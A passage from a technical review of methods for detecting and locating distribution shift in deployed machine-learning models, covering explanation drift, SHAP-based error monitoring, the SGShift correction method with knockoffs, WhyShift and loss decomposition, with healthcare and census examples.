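A monitor is most useful if it raises an alarm before the model starts to fail. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) applied explanations to emergency-department admissions during COVID-19. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) points out that such studies test whether explanations change, but not whether they change before performance drops.

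They tested how early explanations change before a model fails, using models that classify networks, such as groups of accounts linked by payments. The explanations score the importance of each link, and a model fails when its sets of plausible answers contain the true answer less often than the stated rate. In simulations of 130 steps, the explanations changed a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before failure when the networks changed gradually, but gave no advance warning when the change was sudden.

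Szandala and Raczkowski attribute the early warning to redundancy. If a model can recognize a class from either of two patterns and one fades, the model switches to the other. Its explanation changes immediately, but its predictions stay correct until the second pattern fades too. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 could do well with only the second pattern. When the first pattern disappeared, their explanations changed a median of 29 steps before failure. For the other 12 models, the alarm typically came after the failure.

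The paper also includes a harmful shift that its main measure missed in all 30 runs. The number of background links grew, which made the predictions unreliable without reducing the importance of the links the model relied on. A second measure, which tracks how importance is distributed among types of links, detected this shift. SHAP values would be less vulnerable to this failure, because they add up to the prediction and so must change if the predictions do.

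### Explaining errors instead of predictions

When outcomes are available, one can explain the model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They calculated each input's SHAP value for the model's loss and plotted these values over time. A negative value means that the input made the prediction more accurate.

To test the plots, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the simulated deployment. The error wasn't visible in the model's overall loss, but the plot for room 6 showed when it began. The plots also revealed two problems that they hadn't planted. A field for general anesthesia had been blank for a while because of a fault in the records system, and the model's errors on procedures for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had gradually changed.

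This kind of monitoring suits predictions of procedure times because the hospital knows the true duration the same day. It can also detect a concept shift that leaves the predictions' explanations unchanged, because the loss depends on the outcome. In the blood-test example, the test result lowers the average log loss by 0.18 at the first hospital and raises it by 0.18 at the hospital with reversed coding.

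## Readmission, COVID-19 and hospital cost data: an additive model that locates changed relationships

Once a hospital has outcomes for its own patients, it can check which of a model's learned relationships no longer hold. Bohlen and colleagues did this by plotting curves from two hospitals and comparing them by eye. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) introduces a more automatic method, SGShift, which leaves the source model unchanged, even if it is opaque, and learns a short list of readable corrections from labeled target data. Each correction is for a feature whose relationship with the outcome seems to have changed.

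These changes are worth looking for. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the census and traffic study described in the first section to 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets. Changes in P(y | x) were still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The explanation-shift detector of Mougan and colleagues doesn't need outcome data, but it can't detect a change in P(y | x) if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

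### Fitting the correction

SGShift models the outcome for a target patient as

g(E[y]) = f(x) + δ0 + δ1φ1(x) + ... + δKφK(x)

Here f(x) is the source model's prediction, on the log-odds scale if the outcome is yes or no. Each φ is a simple function of the inputs, such as a single input. The intercept δ0 moves every prediction by the same amount. SGShift chooses the corrections δ that minimize

(average loss on target patients) + λ(|δ1| + ... + |δK|)

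The loss measures prediction error, for example log loss for a yes-or-no outcome. The second part is a penalty that keeps a correction at exactly zero unless it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. If λ is large, all the corrections are zero. As λ decreases, features begin to get corrections, and their order ranks them by the strength of the evidence for a change.

The blood-test example from the first section needs only one feature. The source model predicts a 60% chance of infection after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, but at the hospital with reversed coding, the true figures are 20% and 60%. The table shows the correction fitted using log loss, with a positive test coded as +1 and a negative one as −1.

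| λ | Intercept | Correction for the test | Prediction after a positive test | Prediction after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.47 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −1.32 | 30% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | −1.79 | 20% | 60% |

The penalty shrinks the correction, so a heavily penalized fit understates how much the relationship has changed.

In the covariate-shift version, the source model is still right, so the intercept and the test's correction are both zero. In the label-shift version, both log-odds fall by 1.79, so the intercept accounts for the whole change and the test's correction stays at zero. SGShift therefore identifies the test only in the reversed-coding version.

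### Allowing for a poor source model

A correction can also be nonzero because the source model was poor from the start. Suppose the source model ignores the blood test and gives everyone a 40% chance of infection. If the second hospital's patients and outcomes are exactly like the first's, SGShift with a very small λ will still give the test a correction of about +0.90.

A version called SGShift-A adds an absorption term, which is a second set of corrections, ω, that applies to both populations:

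- **Source patients:** f(x) + Σ ωφ(x)
- **Target patients:** f(x) + Σ ωφ(x) + Σ δφ(x)

Each set has its own penalty. In the example, an ω of about 0.90 corrects the model at both hospitals, so δ has nothing left to correct. This version needs source data, whereas the basic version needs only the source model and labeled target data. A hospital that bought a model without its training data could use the basic version but couldn't tell whether the model was poor or the relationship had changed.

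### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

With dozens of features, some corrections will be nonzero by chance. A third version, SGShift-K, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial features that serve as controls. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes how to use them without assuming anything about how the outcome depends on the inputs.

A knockoff reproduces a real feature's correlations with the other features but provides no additional information about the outcome. Swapping any set of real features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features the same. Shuffling a feature's values among patients wouldn't achieve this, because it would destroy the correlations. An unchanged feature could then look better than its shuffled copy just because it is correlated with a feature that did change.

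SGShift-K fits corrections for the real features and the knockoffs together, then calculates for each feature

W = |correction for the real feature| − |correction for its knockoff|

If a feature's relationship with the outcome hasn't changed, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the very positive ones arose by chance. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

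(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the tolerated false discovery rate, the expected proportion of selected features that are false. For example, if 12 features have W of at least t and one has W of −t or less, the ratio is 2/12, or 17%. That is acceptable if q is 20% but not if it is 10%.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a q of 10% means the procedure must select at least ten features or none, even when no value of W is very negative. If only three relationships have changed, one run will usually select nothing. This is awkward for a method that assumes few changes, so users need to consider the likely number of changes when choosing q.

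The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the inputs is known, which is rarely true of hospital records. Candès and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which an estimated distribution worked well enough. Knockoffs are also random, so two runs can select different features. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) presents a way to pool several runs and keep the guarantee. The latest version of SGShift uses this method and notes that keeping only the features most runs select doesn't provide the same guarantee.

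### Tests with simulated changes

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three healthcare datasets.

| Outcome | Features | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | 33 | 49,213 non-emergency admissions | 24,402 emergency admissions |
| Hospitalization with COVID-19 | 30 | 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022 | 2,219 patients diagnosed in January 2022, early in the Omicron period |
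| Hospital costs of critically ill patients | 64 | 5,453 patients who survived their stay | 1,817 patients who died in the hospital |

The readmission task is supposed to cover readmissions within 30 days, but 51% of the source patients and 44% of the target patients are labeled as readmitted. Those rates are very high for 30 days, so the label may include later readmissions. The cost data are useful for testing but don't represent a realistic deployment, because a hospital can't know at admission which patients will die.

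Nobody knows which relationships changed in these data, so the researchers simulated outcomes for the real patients. They first fitted a generator model to the real source outcomes and used it to simulate new ones. For the target patients, they altered the generator's output according to randomly chosen features. They trained a separate source model on the simulated source outcomes. Each method then had to identify the chosen features. The generator and the source model could each be one of four types, such as a decision tree or gradient boosting, which gave 16 combinations per dataset.

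They compared SGShift with three baselines, all of which train one model on the source and another on the target:

- **Diff** fits a sparse regression to the difference between the two models' predictions.
- **WhyShift** fits a decision tree to that difference.
- **SHAP** looks for features whose SHAP values differ most between the two models. This is an adaptation of the method by Mougan and colleagues, which uses only one model.

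For each dataset, the table gives AUCs for the 12 combinations in which the generator and the source model were of different types. Here the AUC measures how well a method ranks altered features above unaltered ones.

| Data | Altered features | Best baseline | Basic SGShift | With absorption | With knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | A few | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Readmission | Over 60% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
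| COVID-19 | A few | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| COVID-19 | Over 60% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Costs | A few | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Costs | Over 60% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The knockoff version did best throughout, even when most features had changed. The absorption term should help most when the source model fits poorly, but it changed the AUC by only −0.05 to +0.02.

The test also favors SGShift. The researchers altered the outcomes on the same scale where SGShift adds its corrections, so the simulated changes had roughly the form the method assumes. WhyShift is meant to find groups of people, so the researchers had to convert its groups into a list of features.

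A method that ranks altered features well can still miss many of them when it selects a list. Lyu and colleagues used the pooled knockoff procedure to select features in tests with a few altered features and different types of model. On average, at most 5% of the selections were false. The procedure found 91% of the altered features in the cost data and 74% in the COVID-19 data, but only 21% in the readmission data, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that its relationship is stable.

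Further tests used fully artificial data and harder conditions. With 500 features and 1,000 cases in each population, every version of SGShift had an AUC above 0.8, while the baselines' performance fell sharply. The average AUC also stayed above 0.8 when neighboring features were correlated at up to 0.9. When the signal was weak, the knockoff version lost accuracy, but the two simpler versions lost almost none.

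### Corrections in the unaltered data

Lyu and colleagues then applied SGShift to the real outcomes. They counted how many features it had to correct to recover 90% of the performance the source model had lost. In the three healthcare datasets, this took less than a third of the features, and sometimes only one. For one model of hospital costs, correcting six features recovered the whole loss. They also found 87 cases in census data where an income model did worse in another state. SGShift recovered the loss in all of them with fewer than half the features.

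These results show that a short correction can often repair a model, but more relationships may have changed than were corrected, because a correction to one feature can compensate for a change in a correlated one. The latest version of the paper acknowledges this limit. Its abstract says only that a model under concept shift may be miscalibrated, while the abstract in the conference listing says that such a model has learned "a fundamentally incorrect representation".

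The researchers also checked whether covariate shift could have caused the losses. Reweighting the source patients to resemble the target patients recovered at most 15% of the loss, so they conclude that covariate shift alone can't explain it. But they suggest that they had too few patients for reweighting to work well, which makes this a weak test.

In the COVID-19 data, respiratory failure was the top-ranked feature for every type of model, and its correction was negative. Lyu and colleagues connect this to evidence that the Omicron variant infects lung cells less effectively and causes less severe lung disease than the earlier Delta variant. Abnormal breathing also had a negative correction.

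This broadly agrees with medical knowledge, but less closely than it seems to. The negative correction means that patients with respiratory failure in their records were hospitalized less often than the source model predicted. A drop in the number of such patients would be a covariate shift, which alone wouldn't require a correction. Their respiratory failure may have been milder, or crowded hospitals may have admitted fewer of them. The data also can't separate the effect of the new variant from the effects of other changes around the same time, such as vaccination.

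The other selected features included chronic ischemic heart disease, being aged 45 to 64, "primary diagnosis" and "insurance claims". The researchers suggest that illnesses outside the lungs began to account for more of the risk. That explanation makes sense for heart disease, but insurance claims are one of the dataset's sources of diagnoses, so the correction for that feature could reflect a change in record-keeping.

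The researchers also looked for changed relationships between gene activity and lupus, an autoimmune disease. A model trained on 149 people of European ancestry had an AUC of 1.0 for Europeans but 0.84 for 107 people of Asian ancestry. SGShift-K selected six of 1,000 genes. Two differ in activity between the ancestries, and earlier research links the other four to genetic variants that are common in Europeans and rare in East Asians. This makes the selection plausible, but a difference in gene activity alone is a covariate shift, not a changed relationship with lupus. They say SGShift finds differences in prediction and isn't designed to identify causes.

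### Comparing two models to find the people affected

WhyShift, which Liu and colleagues developed, looks for the people whose outcomes have become different instead of the features responsible:

1. Train a domain classifier.
2. Use it to give more weight to the kinds of people who are common in both populations.
3. Train one model on the weighted source cases and another on the weighted target cases.
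4. Fit a shallow decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, and report the groups where the difference is large.

In the comparison of income in California and Puerto Rico, the method identified college-educated people who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs require a lot of communication, so Liu and colleagues tried adding English proficiency as a variable. As the first section described, this removed most of the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a fix for one target may not work for another.

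The identified group was also useful for deciding which data to collect. The researchers added 250 people from Puerto Rico, chosen either at random or from the group, to the Californian training data. Across five types of model, choosing people from the group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than choosing them at random.

WhyShift can detect some changes that an additive correction misses. Suppose a positive blood test has become a stronger sign of infection in men and a weaker one, by the same amount, in women. If there are as many men as women, the two changes roughly cancel and SGShift will give the test a correction close to zero. WhyShift uses absolute differences, so opposite changes don't cancel. SGShift can be given a term for each pair of features, but 64 features would require 2,016 of these terms.

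When Lyu and colleagues simulated changed interactions in the cost data, SGShift-K had no interaction terms but still identified the features involved with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the best baseline. The changed interactions must have affected the single-feature corrections, which would not happen if the changes balanced out perfectly.

SGShift gives the direction and size of each correction, and the corrected model is ready to use. WhyShift describes a group, which may help someone think of a missing variable. But WhyShift needs enough labeled target data to train a second model, and the Puerto Rico analysis used data from 4,000 people.

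### Dividing a performance loss between inputs and relationships

Before looking for a changed relationship, it makes sense to check how much of the loss comes from one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss into three parts. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected error for cases with inputs x in the source P and the target Q. These can be compared only for inputs that occur in both, so the method defines a shared distribution S with density

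s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is high where both populations have many cases. With E for an average, the increase in error from source to target is the sum of

- **Harder familiar cases:** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- **Changed relationship:** E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- **Unfamiliar cases:** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

There are no real cases from S, so the method reweights the source and target cases. It weights each source case by a domain classifier's probability that the case belongs to the target, and each target case by the probability that it belongs to the source.

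In the next table, the invented model classifies everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as infected, which gives it an error rate of 30% at the first hospital. The table combines the first and third parts as the effect of inputs.

| Second hospital | Change in error (points) | Due to inputs | Due to the relationship | SGShift's intercept | SGShift's correction for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
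| Covariate shift | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label shift | +2.5 | −5.9 | +8.4 | −1.79 | 0 |
| Reversed coding | +40.0 | 0 | +40.0 | 0 | −1.79 |

Under label shift, the two effects nearly cancel, so error may change little even when P(y | x) changes substantially. SGShift's intercept also shows that the change is the same for everyone.

Cai and colleagues tested the decomposition on models that predict employment from census data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

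| Source and target | Harder familiar cases | Changed relationship | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method correctly identified each of these shifts, which the researchers had built themselves. The results also suggested different remedies. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, and collecting data on all ages raised it in the second case from 66% to 73%. In the third, most of the loss came from unfamiliar cases, which would normally suggest collecting new data, but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two parts for inputs is somewhat arbitrary.

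The second case also shows a weakness in SGShift. If a model is trained only on people up to 25, its predictions for a 50-year-old will often be wrong. SGShift would probably correct them with a term for age, which looks like a changed relationship even though the relationship is the same. The absorption term wouldn't help, because it is learned from the source data, which contain no older people. Using the decomposition first would prevent this mistake, but the decomposition isn't valid either if the populations share no inputs.

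Whether a relationship has changed can also depend on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues examined two neural networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. The first, an ordinary network, lost 7.4 points of accuracy, all because the inputs had changed. The second was trained to make its internal features hard to tell apart between the two periods. This reduced the loss from changed inputs to 1.7 points, but a changed relationship between the features and land use added 5.3 points, so the total loss hardly improved.

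The decomposition gives only a total for changed relationships and doesn't show which features are involved. It also works only with performance measures that average over individual cases, which excludes the F1 score and the AUC. A later paper, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), uses Shapley values to divide each part of the performance difference among individual variables. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first search for subgroups with an unacceptable loss and then test which variables explain that loss.

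### How many target outcomes are needed

SGShift needs fewer target outcomes than training a new model usually does. In the simulated cost data, the knockoff version found over half of the altered features with 100 target patients and over 85% with 500, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But every patient has a cost, and a cost gives more information than a yes-or-no outcome. For a rare outcome such as death in intensive care, 500 patients in Dresden would include only about 29 deaths, so a hospital would probably need many more patients to find the same changes.

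Without any target outcomes, locating the change requires a stronger assumption. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, assume that only the outcome and a few inputs have shifted. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that its method identified the shifted features more accurately than two earlier methods in most tests, by up to 60%. The researchers created the shifts in those tests by splitting the data on a few features, so the assumption was true by design.
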